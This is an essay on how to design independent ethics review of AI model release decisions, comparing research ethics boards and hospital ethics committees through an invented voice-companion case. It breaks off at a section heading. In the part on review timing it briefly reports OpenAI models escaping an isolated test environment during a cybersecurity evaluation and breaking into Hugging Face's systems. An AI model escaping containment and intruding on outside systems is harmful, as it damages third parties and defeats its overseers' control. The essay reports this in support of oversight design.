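# Ethics review of AI model release decisions: how to structure it and keep the reviewers independent

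## What a release decision is and how ethics committees work in medicine

A release decision is the choice of whether, when, to whom and in what form to make an AI model available. The company or laboratory that built the model (the developer) usually makes this choice itself. In an ethics review, people other than the project team judge in a structured way whether a plan is justified for those it affects. Medicine has two established kinds of committee that do this. Research ethics committees decide whether studies on people may start, and hospital ethics committees advise on hard decisions about the care of individual patients. A review of model releases could borrow from either, but the two work so differently that the choice between them matters.

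In an invented example, a developer has built a voice companion, a model that people talk to aloud for company, and wants to release it in six weeks. The developer could run the model on its own servers or publish its files for anyone to download. It expects 2 million users within six months, including 100,000 (5%) under 18.

### Forms of release

People often speak of AI models as either open or closed. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) rejects that division as a false dichotomy and builds on a finer scale. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, distinguished six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, cloud-based or API, downloadable, and fully open. (An API, or application programming interface, lets other companies' software send requests to a model that stays on the developer's side.)

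At the closed end, only the developer's own staff use the model directly, but the public may still see its output every day. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023), for example, counts Google's use of its own language model in Google Search as internal. A somewhat wider release gives access to a limited group, such as outside auditors or red-teamers, who attack a model to find its faults. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) describes giving such people access before the general public. With hosted access, outside users reach the model through the developer's servers. With downloadable weights, the developer publishes the learned numbers that make the model work, and people run it on their own machines. A fully open release adds the source code, the training data and the remaining documentation.

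A developer can undo only some kinds of release. While the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can enforce rules of use, monitor activity and cut off users. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) traces this idea to earlier work by Shevlane, who named it structured access. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) points out that if the developer at first admits only a few selected companies to a hosted API, it can update or shut down every instance with minimal disruption. Once someone else has copied published weights, the developer cannot shut down that copy, and releasing a safer version does not remove it.

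Whether a release can be reversed therefore depends more on where the files are stored than on how many people have access. A gated download, in which the developer gives the weights to a few identified recipients, is hard to reverse even though the release is small. Withdrawing hosted access only stops further harm. If the companion gives a lonely fourteen-year-old bad advice in week two, shutting it down in week three does not undo the effects of that advice.

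In a staged release, the developer starts with trusted partners or hosted access, looks for dangerous capabilities, perhaps does more safety training, and publishes the weights only once it is confident that the model poses little risk. The order can't be reversed, because the developer can't take back published weights. Offering both forms at once doesn't help much either. Stability AI ran a web service, DreamStudio, on top of its image model Stable Diffusion while also offering the model for download. In a case like that, the company can't take back the downloaded copies, whatever the terms of the web service. A reviewer could therefore approve hosted access for the companion developer provisionally and look again in a month, but approval of downloadable weights would be final on the day they were published.

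### What safety tests answer and what ethics review answers

Technical safety tests establish what a model can do and how it behaves. Ethics review considers whether releasing it is justified, for whom and on what conditions. Suppose testers run the voice companion through 1,000 conversations in which a user hints at self-harm, and it responds badly in five. That result doesn't depend on who reads it, but reviewers still have to judge whether the rate is acceptable when 100,000 of the users are minors, and whether the company should admit only adults until the rate falls.

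In medical research, investigators and review committees have long had separate roles in assessing a study's risks and benefits. Under the Belmont Report, a 1979 statement of research ethics that the US Department of Health and Human Services still publishes, an investigator uses the assessment to check that the study is properly designed. A review committee uses the same assessment to determine whether the risks to the people in the study "are justified".

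Test results alone do not determine whether releasing a model is ethical. The companion might pass every test its developer can devise, yet be so agreeable that some teenagers stop seeing their friends. Releasing it may then be wrong even though nothing has malfunctioned. A model that fails a test badly may still be fit for release to twenty researchers who know about the failure and want to study it.

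Reviewers still need test results, because without them they would be guessing about the model. The Belmont Report says reviewers should separate the nature, probability and magnitude of each risk as clearly as they can and check the investigator's estimates against known facts, though it also says quantitative techniques will only rarely be available. If there were no reviewers, the testers would have to decide on their own how much risk other people should bear. A company rule that ties release to a test score still depends on that judgment, because someone had to decide how much risk was tolerable in order to set the score.

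### Research ethics committees

Research ethics committees exist because researchers abused people. The Nuremberg trials of doctors who had experimented on concentration camp prisoners produced the first widely copied code of research conduct. The decisive scandals in the United States came later. In their introduction to the AMA Journal of Ethics' *Clinical Ethics Consultation* (2016), Karel-Bart Celie and Kenneth Prager point to physician Henry Beecher's 1966 article on abusive research practices and journalist Jean Heller's 1972 exposure of the Tuskegee syphilis study, in which the US Public Health Service observed the untreated course of the disease in disadvantaged rural Black men and withheld effective treatment long after it had become generally available. Congress responded in 1974 with a statute that required institutional review boards (IRBs), the American name for research ethics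 committees, and set up the commission that wrote the Belmont Report.

The commission settled on three principles and tied each of them to a practical requirement:

- Respect for persons means treating people as capable of making their own decisions, and protecting those whose capacity to do so is limited. It leads to informed consent, for which people need adequate information, must understand it, and must agree without coercion or undue influence.
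- Beneficence means doing no harm, and making possible benefits as large and possible harms as small as one can. It leads to the assessment of risks and benefits.
- Justice concerns who receives the benefits of research and who carries its burdens. It leads to fair selection of the people studied, so that researchers do not keep turning to the poor or the institutionalised because they are easy to reach or to manipulate.

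The commission acknowledged that the principles cannot be applied like a formula. For example, respect for persons seems to require that prisoners be free to volunteer for a study like anyone else, but it also calls for protecting them, because prison conditions can push people into volunteering for things they would otherwise refuse. Research on children raises a similar difficulty. The commission left open whether a study is admissible if it poses more than minimal risk to the children in it and has no direct benefit for them. Some people hold that it is not, while others reply that such a limit would rule out much research that promises great benefit to children in future.

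In practice, a committee judges a written protocol, which states the study's objective and the procedures for reaching it. The researchers may not begin until the committee has approved the protocol. HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) sets out the current American rules, which apply this requirement to research on people that federal departments conduct, support or regulate. The committee can also hold the researchers to the protocol afterwards. They must get its approval before changing the study, unless the change is necessary to remove an immediate hazard to participants.

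Under 45 CFR 46.107, a board needs at least five members of varying backgrounds. At least one must have mainly scientific concerns and at least one mainly nonscientific concerns. At least one must have no other affiliation with the institution and no immediate family member who is affiliated with it. Members with a conflicting interest in a project may supply information about it but may not take part in its review. The board can invite outside experts, who do not vote. A board that regularly reviews research on children or other vulnerable groups must consider adding someone who knows and has worked with them. This requirement would matter for the voice companion.

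These minimum requirements are rather low. A board can act when a majority of its members is present, including one nonscientist, and a majority of those present can approve a study. On a board of five, three members can meet and two of them can approve a study. The quorum rule does not require the unaffiliated member to attend.

An institutional review board (IRB) can approve a study, require changes or refuse it. If it refuses, it must give its reasons in writing and let the investigator respond. The institution's officials may stop an approved study, but they may not let one go ahead without the board's approval. The board can also suspend or end a study that breaks its conditions or has led to unexpected serious harm, and it reviews riskier studies again at least once a year. A single experienced reviewer can approve certain low-risk studies, but only the full board can refuse them.

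To approve a study, the board must find, among other things, that the researchers have minimised the risks, that the remaining risks are reasonable in relation to the expected benefits and knowledge, and that vulnerable participants have additional safeguards. The board considers effects on the people in the study but, under the rules, not the long-range effects of applying the results. That restriction would be a poor fit for reviewing a product meant for millions of people.

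This process takes time. Indiana University's *IU HRPP Quarterly Report* (2024) gives a 2022 median of 42 days from a complete submission to approval by the full board at programmes accredited by AAHRPP, an accrediting body for research protection. The median for the expedited procedure was 18 days. Indiana's own board took 21 days. The companion developer's entire timetable is six weeks, the same as the median for full-board approval.

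AI researchers already have a little contact with this system. McKee (2023), in *Human Participants in AI Research*, used a language model to read the proceedings of two large AI conferences and found that roughly 9% of the papers collected data from people. About a quarter of those papers reported independent ethical review (54% at NeurIPS and 10% at AAAI), though some of the rest may have had a review and not mentioned it.

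### Hospital ethics committees

Hospital ethics committees grew out of legal disputes over the refusal of life-sustaining treatment, according to *Hospital Ethics Committees, Consultants, and Courts* (Annas and Grodin, 2016). *Why Did Hospital Ethics Committees Emerge in the US?* (Aulisio, 2016) reports that 1% of US hospitals had a committee in the early 1980s and over 90% did by the late 1990s. No federal law required hospitals to have one. The main accrediting body for hospitals asks only for a "mechanism" for handling ethical conflicts and does not specify what that means.

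An ethics consultation starts with a request about a particular patient, rather than a submitted protocol. A family may want to continue treatment that the doctors think futile, or a patient may refuse an operation that would save his life. Fox, Danis and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics Consultation in U.S. Hospitals*, surveyed a random sample of 600 general hospitals, of which 462 took part. In every hospital with an active consultation service, anyone involved in a case could ask for help, and hardly any service required the attending physician's permission. The full committee rarely meets for a consultation; most hospitals send a small team, and the median number of people on a case is four. The team usually reads the patient's record and talks to the staff, and 70% of services often or always speak one-on-one with the patient or family.

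The team then gives advice. In the survey, services recommended a single best course of action in 46% of cases and described a range of acceptable ones in 50%. Under the American Medical Association's ethics code, committees should be advisers and educators "rather than decision makers". AMA guidance adds that nobody should have to accept a recommendation, but that physicians and others in the institution who decline to follow one should explain why. That duty gives a committee without formal power some influence over the people who make the decision.

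Ethics consultants can give advice quickly. *Clinical ethics case consultation in a university department of cardiology* describes 24 consultations in one hospital department. The consultant met the care team within 24 hours of the request in all but two cases, and the median time from that meeting to a recommendation was one day. This department had an unusual advantage, since 18 of the 24 requests came out of a regular weekly conversation between the consultant and a senior physician. A committee that first meets its clinicians in a crisis would probably be slower. It might also lack practice, since Fox and colleagues estimate that US hospitals handle 68,000 case consultations a year but the median service handles three.

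A quick ethics consultation can miss important facts about the patient, as a teaching case in the AMA Journal of Ethics shows. An unconscious man arrives at an emergency department after an overdose, with a do-not-resuscitate form and a letter defending rational suicide in his pocket. His physician telephones the director of the ethics committee, who reasons that the physician may refrain from resuscitating him, and the man dies half an hour later. His daughter then arrives and explains that he had seemed depressed since his brother died two months before. She dismisses the consultation as a "short conversation with someone who knew nothing" about him.

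In his commentary on the case, Jeremy Simon says such haste is warranted only when relevant information is missing, delay would close off the choice, and whatever one does is irreversible. The staff's feeling that it is time to decide does not count. By this test, a launch date six weeks away is not an emergency, because a developer that waits can still release the model later.

The table compares the two kinds of committee. Its rules and figures are from the US, except for the hospital timing, which comes only from the cardiology department.

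| | Research ethics committee | Hospital ethics committee |
|---|---|---|
| Who asks | The researchers, who must | Anyone involved in the patient's care, by choice |
| When | Before the study starts, and again during riskier studies | When a hard decision or a conflict arises |
| What the committee examines | A written protocol: risks, benefits, consent, selection of participants | One patient's situation, through records and conversations |
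| What power it has | Approves, demands changes, refuses, suspends | Advises; others decide |
| How fast | Median 42 days to full-board approval, 18 days if expedited | First meeting usually within 24 hours, advice about a day later |

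## What carries over from medical ethics review, and what does not

Most model releases fall outside the rules that govern research ethics committees. The US rules define research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge, and a product launch usually isn't one. In Relias Media's *IRBs Are Reviewing Artificial Intelligence Research, Outside Expertise Needed*, the pathologist Brian Jackson gives the example of a widely used algorithm that underestimated the future health needs of Black patients. It had no IRB oversight because hospitals used it for case management, not research. A developer that sets up an ethics review of its releases is therefore mostly free to choose which parts of medical ethics review to adopt.

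### Prior approval, the protocol and lay members

Prior approval carries over from medical ethics review. When a model's weights will be downloadable, approval before release is the reviewers' only real control. Federal rules make a research ethics board's refusal binding, but a committee at an AI company has no such authority unless the developer or a legislature grants it.

The approval also has to apply to something that stays the same for a while. *Ethics Review of AI research* (Kerasidou, Melham and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop at which Oxford researchers and committee members discussed how the university reviews AI studies. One worry was that the best AI technique for a study might change between approval and the start of the work. The voice companion could change just as easily, for example by gaining a long-term memory three weeks after launch. The medical rule on changes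 to an approved study would work here too. If the approval named a model version and a form of access, the developer could switch off a harmful feature at once but would need approval before adding a new one.

A written protocol carries over only in part. In a drug trial, the protocol fixes the dose, the length of treatment and who may receive it. A release plan for an AI companion can fix what the developer will do, such as admitting only adults or ending sessions after an hour, but users decide what to use the companion for, and someone may ask it whether to stop taking a prescribed drug. With downloadable weights, even the developer's own rules are weak, because anyone who has the files can remove the session limit. A written plan is still useful because reviewers can later compare what the developer did with what it promised.

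The use of lay members carries over most easily, because deciding how much risk to teenagers is tolerable takes no training in machine learning. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Looking before we leap* (2022), a British study of how ethics committees handle AI research, recommends that committees also include the perspectives of people the research will eventually affect. For the companion, that might mean a youth worker or someone who has relied on such a product.

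A panel made up only of lay people would have a different weakness, a lack of technical expertise. *Training Ethically Responsible AI Researchers* (Yuan, Vanea and colleagues, 2020) lists problems with overseeing AI research, drawing on a paper by the bioethicist Phoebe Friesen and colleagues, and the first is that committees often lack this expertise. Jackson similarly argues that many of the risks sit inside a "black box", and that committee members may not know which questions to ask to understand them.

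### Consent without a list of participants

The current US rules on informed consent in medical research, in eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects* (2017), require a researcher to begin with the key reasons for and against taking part and to leave an opportunity for discussion. The consent form may not include a waiver of the person's legal rights.

Clicking "I agree" to the companion's terms of service meets almost none of these requirements, and such terms commonly limit the company's liability. In the first conversation, the developer could tell users that they are talking to a machine, what it records, and what is known about dependence on such products. It could also make leaving easy. These steps would be worth taking, but they would not make its 2 million customers consenting participants, least of all the 100,000 who are minors.

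A release can also put people at risk who never see the terms of service. A user may tell an AI companion about his sister's illness, or a fraudster may use downloaded weights to imitate a young man's voice in a call to his grandmother. Neither the sister nor the grandmother has agreed to the risk, and the developer could hardly give every such person a veto. In ordinary medical research, participants' consent is part of what justifies exposing them to risk. Medicine has a narrow exception for emergency research, in which investigators consult a community because individual patients cannot consent in time. Reviewers of a model release need a stronger case on the other grounds because the people at risk have not consented.

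The American definition of a human subject would not cover the grandmother either. It requires that an investigator obtain information about a living person by intervening or interacting with them, or use their identifiable private information or biospecimens, and the developer has done neither with her.

A medical study team knows who its participants are, so it can exclude people at special risk, monitor the others and tell them about significant new findings. A developer that hosts its model has a list of accounts, though it may not know the users' ages. If it releases downloadable weights, it may have no list at all.

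A model release can also reach far more people than a clinical trial. *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, cites a count of over 38,000 people in the trials behind 50 new therapies, or roughly 760 per therapy. The companion is meant to reach 2 million. If the model seriously harmed one user in 10,000, the full release would harm 200 people, but a group of 760 would have only about a 7% chance of including at least one case. A small hosted stage is the closest thing a release has to a clinical trial, and reviewers should expect it to miss harms this rare.

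### Checking later and advising quickly

Continuing review fits hosted access well because reviewers could suspend a hosted model, if the developer gave them that power, much as a research board suspends a study. A board may also observe the research or have a third party observe it. For a release, the equivalent would be a right to inspect the developer's monitoring directly instead of relying on the developer's summary.

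Medical ethics review is a poor guide to when a released model should be reviewed again. The companion would have passed 2 million users long before a yearly review, and American studies that qualify for expedited review need no continuing review by default. The Ada Lovelace Institute describes academic committees that make no further checks once they have approved a project. Reviewers of a hosted model would need to look at it again within weeks of release. If the weights were downloadable, their findings could only improve the next model.

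Hospital-style advice suits the questions that come up around a release better than the release decision itself. Suppose that ten days after launch, a moderator finds the companion chatbot encouraging a user to fast. By evening, staff need to decide whether to contact the user, whose conversations were supposed to be private, and whether to block the subject of fasting for everyone. Two or three people could read the record, talk to those involved and give advice within a day. The hospital custom of letting anyone involved in a case ask for advice would also be useful, since the moderator would not need a manager's permission.

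In a bedside consultation, the ethics consultant can ask what the patient wants, or would have wanted, and the answer often resolves much of the case. Reviewers of a release decision have no such guide, because a model with two million future users has no single set of wishes to consult, and most of those users have not yet heard of the product.

### Effects that research boards leave out

The part of medical ethics review that fits model release decisions worst is a US rule, 45 CFR 46.111(a)(2). Under it, boards "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained" in a study as research risks within their responsibility. The regulation gives effects on public policy as an example. The political scientist Margaret Levi described this to Relias Media as a legal prohibition on considering the downstream consequences of research.

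The exclusion has a respectable argument behind it. Without it, a board could block a study of policing because its members disliked the policies that might follow, and a committee has no special skill at predicting remote effects. But the same paragraph lets the board count the importance of the expected knowledge in the study's favour, so the board can weigh the wider benefits of the results but not their wider harms. This may do little damage in a small study of consenting adults. In a review of the companion, though, the developer could cite lower loneliness across the population while the reviewers ignored what happens to friendships in a school where half the pupils use it.

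The exclusion has visibly affected AI research. The Ada Lovelace Institute lists controversial projects that passed institutional review, including image recognition systems said to identify homosexuality or criminality from pictures. The main danger was to people who might later be subjected to these methods, and a committee that looks only at how researchers treat their participants has no reason to consider them.

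A release review should drop the exclusion of distant effects, but it still needs some limit, or a meeting about a voice companion could turn into one about the future of human relationships. A workable limit would be to consider a distant effect only when someone can describe how this particular release would cause it and whom it would affect.

### Proposals for repair

A 2021 paper by Friesen and colleagues on health research that uses AI examined the IRB model and recommended that risk and uncertainty trigger a review, rather than whether a project counts as research. Friesen told Relias Media that regulators would have to make this change because individual boards cannot. A company writing its own policy can adopt the test without waiting for regulators, and the companion would then go to review regardless of what the developer called it.

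The same paper recommended clear authority over approval and open decision-making. Friesen said this applied especially to the new boards in the technology industry, many of which are "advisory, internal, and hidden from public view". Outsiders therefore can't easily tell which releases these boards have reviewed, or how well they reviewed them. Yuan and colleagues prefer to start earlier, by training researchers to notice ethical problems in their own work. They concede that someone would also have to review the training, which may bring back the original problems. Training the companion's engineers might well improve the model, but it would not make them independent of their own launch schedule.

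The proposals largely agree that review should happen more than once. The Ada Lovelace Institute held workshops with 42 members of AI and data science research institutions and interviewed eight experts. It recommends reviewing high-risk research at several stages, such as when researchers collect data and again when they publish. The Oxford workshop recommended trying a "rolling review" of projects that are likely to change. For the companion, reviewers might meet before a small hosted trial, before general access, and again before anyone publishes the weights.

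The Oxford participants generally agreed that established principles, such as avoiding harm and respecting autonomy, still hold for research involving AI, and that existing committees are a good basis for reviewing it. They asked for a panel of specialists whom committees could consult quickly, and a register of AI studies and their review outcomes. They also warned against treating every project as high-risk just because it involves AI. Kerasidou and colleagues report that the university is setting up the panel and the register and is still considering whether rolling review would be useful. These are the considered opinions of people who know the work, but they come from a half-day meeting at one university, written up by people who attended.

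The two bodies disagree about who should judge wider social effects. The Ada Lovelace Institute thinks research ethics committees should do it, starting from a statement by the researchers. The participants at Oxford found it hard to make recommendations on the subject and suggested that funders, data banks or the bodies that approve new technologies might be better placed to judge. Stanford has tried a separate process, the Ethics and Society Review. It makes sense for a university laboratory to leave the question to others when its work is years from use. But a developer about to publish a model may have nobody to leave it to, so its reviewers have to consider social effects even if they are not very good at it.

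*A Review-Based Regulatory Framework for AI* (Llopis, Prastacos and Vonortas, 2026) goes furthest in changing whom the review protects. It replaces the human subject with an "object of research" that includes the communities an AI system affects: its direct users, third parties on whom it acts, and populations affected by its system-wide deployment. Without this change, the paper argues, the Belmont principles of respect, beneficence and justice do not cover the people at risk. For the companion, the three groups would be the lonely people who talk to it, the grandmother on the telephone, and perhaps a generation of teenagers, including those who never use it.

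This correction is right, but it makes the reviewers' job harder. Individuals can consent and withdraw, but it isn't obvious what respect for persons requires when the affected party is a generation. Reviewers would also still have to weigh a mild benefit to very many users against severe harm to a few non-users.

### Whether precedent can keep up with the models

Llopis and colleagues also propose a change to how regulators sort AI systems by risk. The European Union's AI Act assigns systems to risk tiers using codified categories. The proposal would keep the tiers but let expert boards place systems in them case by case, so that the classification develops through precedent. They argue that nobody can list in advance what a fast-moving technology will be able to do.

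A panel can use precedent only if it can find earlier decisions and read the reasons for them. Medical boards don't provide much of this access. A board sends its reasons for a refusal to the investigator and the institution, and its minutes must record the votes, the basis for any changes it required and a summary of disputed issues. The federal rules in the eCFR require the institution or board to keep these records for at least three years and make them available to federal inspectors, but not to publish them. The Ada Lovelace Institute says that committees work independently and often do not evaluate one another's decisions, and that many corporate committees keep their decisions secret to protect intellectual property. Oxford's register would help only within Oxford.

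Llopis and colleagues hold that medical oversight evolved through precedent. If so, the published decisions of local boards probably contributed little. A company panel could write better decisions, but it would have to state what it approved, on what evidence, and despite what objections. It could explain its reasons without revealing trade secrets.

Comparable cases are harder to find in AI review than in medical review. Suppose a panel had restricted a text-only companion to adults because it responded badly in five of 1,000 test conversations about self-harm. A new companion speaks, remembers earlier conversations and has the same failure rate. The new panel can learn almost nothing about this model's behaviour from the old test result, but the earlier judgement that five in 1,000 is too many for children still applies, and a panel that wanted to depart from it would have to explain why.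 Precedents about what a type of model can do will go out of date quickly, while those about how much risk is acceptable, and to whom, should last much longer. A published decision would be more useful if it stated the two separately.

Even then, a young system of precedent has dangers. A single developer makes only a few major releases a year, so early decisions would carry great weight, and a lenient first one could set the standard for the rest. Nobody would know whether an approval had been wise unless someone reported what happened afterwards. Developers would also find it harder to predict how reviewers would classify a new product. A written list of risk classes, revised often, looks like a safer start, with published decisions clarifying what the list leaves vague.

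### Whether medical review works

Llopis and colleagues say that the medical system has accommodated technologies nobody foresaw, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. How well the system protects people is much less certain. The GAO reported in 2023 that the two federal offices that oversee about 2,300 American review boards had never assessed how well the boards' reviews protect the people in studies, although official bodies had been recommending such an assessment since 1998.

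The offices inspect boards infrequently. The Office for Human Research Protections completed an average of seven inspections a year from 2010 to 2021, covering less than 1% of its boards annually. It found that the board had broken the rules in 52% of the inspections not prompted by a complaint or incident. The Food and Drug Administration inspected far more boards and called for official action in only 4% of cases. Its warning and restriction letters most often concerned poor minutes and missing written procedures. A board could keep excellent minutes and still have poor judgement, so neither figure is strong evidence of how well boards protect research participants.

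Measuring how well a board protects research participants is difficult, for reasons that would also apply to AI. The GAO found that no validated measures exist, and that a board's contribution is hard to separate from that of the investigators, the sponsor and the institution. After its report, federal officials met with experts to discuss possible measures. The GAO closed its recommendation as implemented, although the health department had adopted no new approach.

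One of the GAO's cases shows that even basic standards can be unsettled. A trial at 22 sites compared two oxygen levels for premature infants, both within professional guidelines, and significantly more infants died in the lower-oxygen group. The federal office found that the board at the lead site had approved consent documents that left out reasonably foreseeable risks, including death. It then put its enforcement on hold while it developed guidance on what "reasonably foreseeable" means, and that guidance was still not final nearly ten years after the finding. Reviewers of an AI release will have to interpret the same phrase, or a similar one, with far less experience to draw on.

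Boards also disagree with one another. Green, Lowery and colleagues (2006) followed one observational study through review at 43 clinics of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. They had designed the study to qualify for expedited review, but only ten sites granted it. Another 31 required full review, one exempted the study and one rejected it as too risky. Some variation is legitimate because local circumstances differ, but these clinics belonged to one national health system and reviewed the same study. The US now generally requires a single board for federally supported research at several American sites. This prevents conflicting decisions but does not show that the board's decision is right.

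Hospital ethics consultation has better evidence, because researchers have tested it in randomised trials. Schneiderman and colleagues published the best-known trial in JAMA in 2003. They enrolled 551 intensive care patients at seven US hospitals, all with a current or imminent conflict over treatment, and offered about half of them an ethics consultation. Mortality did not differ between the groups. Among the patients who died in hospital, those in the consultation group spent about three fewer days there and 1.7 fewer days on a ventilator. Of the staff, patients and relatives who gave their views, 87% found the consultations helpful.

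A later trial found no such effect. *Seeking to Reduce Nonbeneficial Treatment in the ICU* (Andereck, McGaughey and colleagues, 2013) covered 384 patients who had been in intensive care for at least five days at one San Francisco hospital. An ethicist worked on every case in the intervention group, whether or not anyone had noticed a conflict. Among patients who died, the average hospital stay was 23 days with the ethicist and 21 without, and days on a ventilator were 14.6 and 13.7. Neither difference was statistically significant, and satisfaction was no higher. Schneiderman co-wrote this paper too.

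The most likely explanation is that ethics advice helps when there is a disagreement to resolve and adds little otherwise, though the second trial had only 108 deaths and could have missed a modest effect. For AI developers, this supports having a small team on call for disputes more than it supports sending an ethicist to every routine meeting. Neither trial directly measured whether decisions were good. A shorter stay before death may mean that doctors spared a patient useless treatment, but the number of days alone can't show that.

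Newer work has not settled the matter. Crico, Sanchini and colleagues (2020) set out to review the literature up to November 2019 in *Evaluating the effectiveness of clinical ethics committees* because the committees' effect on clinical practice was still unclear. *A two-center pilot study on the effects of clinical ethics support* (2022) reports preliminary evidence that structured moral discussions among staff reduced the use of coercion on acute psychiatric wards, and calls for a larger randomised trial. *The effect of shared decision-making for critically ill patients*, a meta-analysis from January 2026, includes both intensive care trials but groups them with palliative care consultations, so it is a poor test of ethics advice alone.

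Developers could test their own reviewers more directly than medicine has. One method experts suggested to the GAO is giving boards mock protocols to see whether they find the ethical problems. The Ada Lovelace Institute and two partners have already written six invented AI and data science proposals for training committees. A developer could write a release file for an imaginary product, plant several faults in it, and give it to two panels that do not confer. This would take a few days' work and show how many faults each panel found and how far the two agreed.

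## Deciding which releases are reviewed and what power reviewers have

Before a panel can review anything, the developer has to decide which releases the panel will review, how early it will receive them, and what happens if it objects. The best time to write these rules is when no product is waiting for approval, because once one is, everyone can see which rules would let it through.

The voice companion is a good test case. Its developer plans to launch it in six weeks but hasn't announced the date, and has never sold a companion before. Nothing suggests the model could help anyone build a weapon or break into a computer network.

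### Which releases go to review

The simplest rule is to send every release to the panel, so that developers can't avoid review by calling a launch an update. But developers change hosted models constantly, and a panel that has to vote on every small correction will soon approve changes without reading them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, suggests that one risk analysis could cover a broad category of models. That would reduce the work, but someone would still have to check that each new model belonged in its category.

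A capability threshold limits review to models that can do something dangerous. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. At that level, a model with the right tools can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The finding meant Astra needed stronger safeguards. Thresholds can also push a company to prepare. In a post on its policy, Anthropic (2026) credits its thresholds with making it build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons.

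In the same post, Anthropic concedes that the thresholds were "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that it was high either. Laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available before the studies finished. A threshold for automating AI research was similarly hard to apply. In a log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) explains that it judged Claude Opus 4.6 to be below that threshold, but that such judgements had become more subjective than it would like.

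Thresholds also give a company a reason to avoid finding that it has crossed one. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, report that this incentive was one of the justifications for rewriting the policy, since crossing a higher threshold could have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. The incentive should be weaker if crossing a threshold only sends a release to reviewers.

A threshold based on reach, such as 100,000 users, would trigger review of the voice companion, which no threshold for weapons or hacking would do. If the companion gained its 2 million users at a steady rate over six months, it would add about 77,000 a week and pass 100,000 in the second week. However, the developer forecasts the number of users, and a developer in a hurry may forecast 95,000 and avoid review. The rule should therefore apply again when the actual count passes the threshold. Nobody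 can reliably count the users of downloadable weights, so publishing them should be enough to trigger review.

A third possibility is to review new uses. If a model had passed review as a tool for writing invoices, the developer would have to return to the panel before selling it as a companion. This suits harms that depend on who is using a model and what for. But the developer would decide what counted as a new use, and it might describe companionship as a minor change in tone. Users also find uses of their own, and some may already be using the invoice tool for companionship.

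Since each trigger misses something, a developer would do better to combine them. For every release, it could file a short notice and answer a few questions about capability, expected users, purpose and form of access. The answers would determine how much review the release got. Friesen and colleagues similarly propose that risk and uncertainty should trigger review.

### Exempt, expedited and full review

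American rules for medical research already sort studies this way. Some low-risk studies, including many surveys of adults, are exempt from most of the rules. Certain listed kinds of study qualify for expedited review if they pose no more than minimal risk, roughly that of daily life or a routine examination. Minor changes to approved studies can qualify too. The full board reviews all other studies.

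| Tier | US medical research | Model releases |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt | Certain low-risk studies, such as many surveys of adults | Repairs that leave the model's behaviour, users and form of access as they were; the developer files a notice |
| Expedited | Listed kinds of minimal-risk study, and minor changes to approved studies; one experienced reviewer can approve but not refuse | Modest changes to an approved hosted model, or a small trial with informed adults; one reviewer approves or passes the case to the panel |
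| Full | Other studies; the board meets and votes | A product's first downloadable weights, a new use involving many or vulnerable people, or a capability above a set threshold |

The idea of minimal risk needs correcting for models because medicine measures it for each participant, and a model can pose very little risk to each user and still hurt many people. For example, if a change to the companion's manner causes a serious crisis in one user in 50,000, the developer should expect 40 crises among 2 million users. The notice should therefore give the expected number of people harmed as well as the risk to each user.

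People also disagree about which tier a case belongs in, as the veterans' clinics did when they reviewed the same study. A written policy should include examples of each tier, and someone outside the product team should apply it. The panel could read a random sample of the exempt notices every month to check whether any important release had been wrongly exempted.

### When the review takes place

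Reviewers who meet before training can influence what the developer trains the model to do. If the developer of a voice companion rewards the model for long conversations, the model may learn to make people feel guilty about hanging up. Changing that goal may take one meeting before training but could take weeks afterward. But reviewers who meet this early can examine only the plan, because there is no model to test yet.

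Training and internal testing can also cause harm before a model is released. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their isolated environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news article from 日本時事新聞, reports that the main model involved was a research model that OpenAI didn't plan to release. A panel that reviewed only planned releases would not have reviewed that model. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward.

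Before staff use, there is a model to review but few people depend on it. Staff use then produces evidence that tests can't. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving some staff a model built for long tasks, which failed in ways that the existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests, added monitoring and then restored limited access. This is a good reason to review a model both before and after staff use. Staff don't represent all users, though. None of the companion developer's staff are fourteen, and its engineers probably know better than most people that they are talking to a machine.

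Reviewers have the most evidence just before public release, but also the least time. Reviews that start after the company has announced a launch date are especially unlikely to change much. This claim rests more on incentives than on measurement. Suppose the companion needs four weeks of retraining to stop it from pressing users to stay. If reviewers discover this in week one, they can have it fixed before the launch. If they discover it in week five, they have to ask the developer to break a public promise after it has bought advertising and signed up partners, so they will probably settle for a warning on the first screen.

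Reviewers with enough power can still move a release date late in the process. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, quotes testimony from the Musk v. Altman trial by Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety and security committee of OpenAI's nonprofit board. Kolter said the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and had held up a model many other times by asking for more information before its final review. The reasons for the delays aren't public, and it's unclear whether OpenAI had already announced any of the dates.

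A panel may review a release too late if it meets rarely or needs long notice. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) describes the working rules of several corporate boards. Google's short-lived council planned four meetings a year, and the board of Axon, which makes police equipment, had two official ones. Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on content on Facebook and Instagram, required eight weeks' notice for an in-person meeting but only two days for a remote one. With eight weeks' notice, the companion would have been on sale for two weeks before the reviewers met.

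### What reviewers can do when they object

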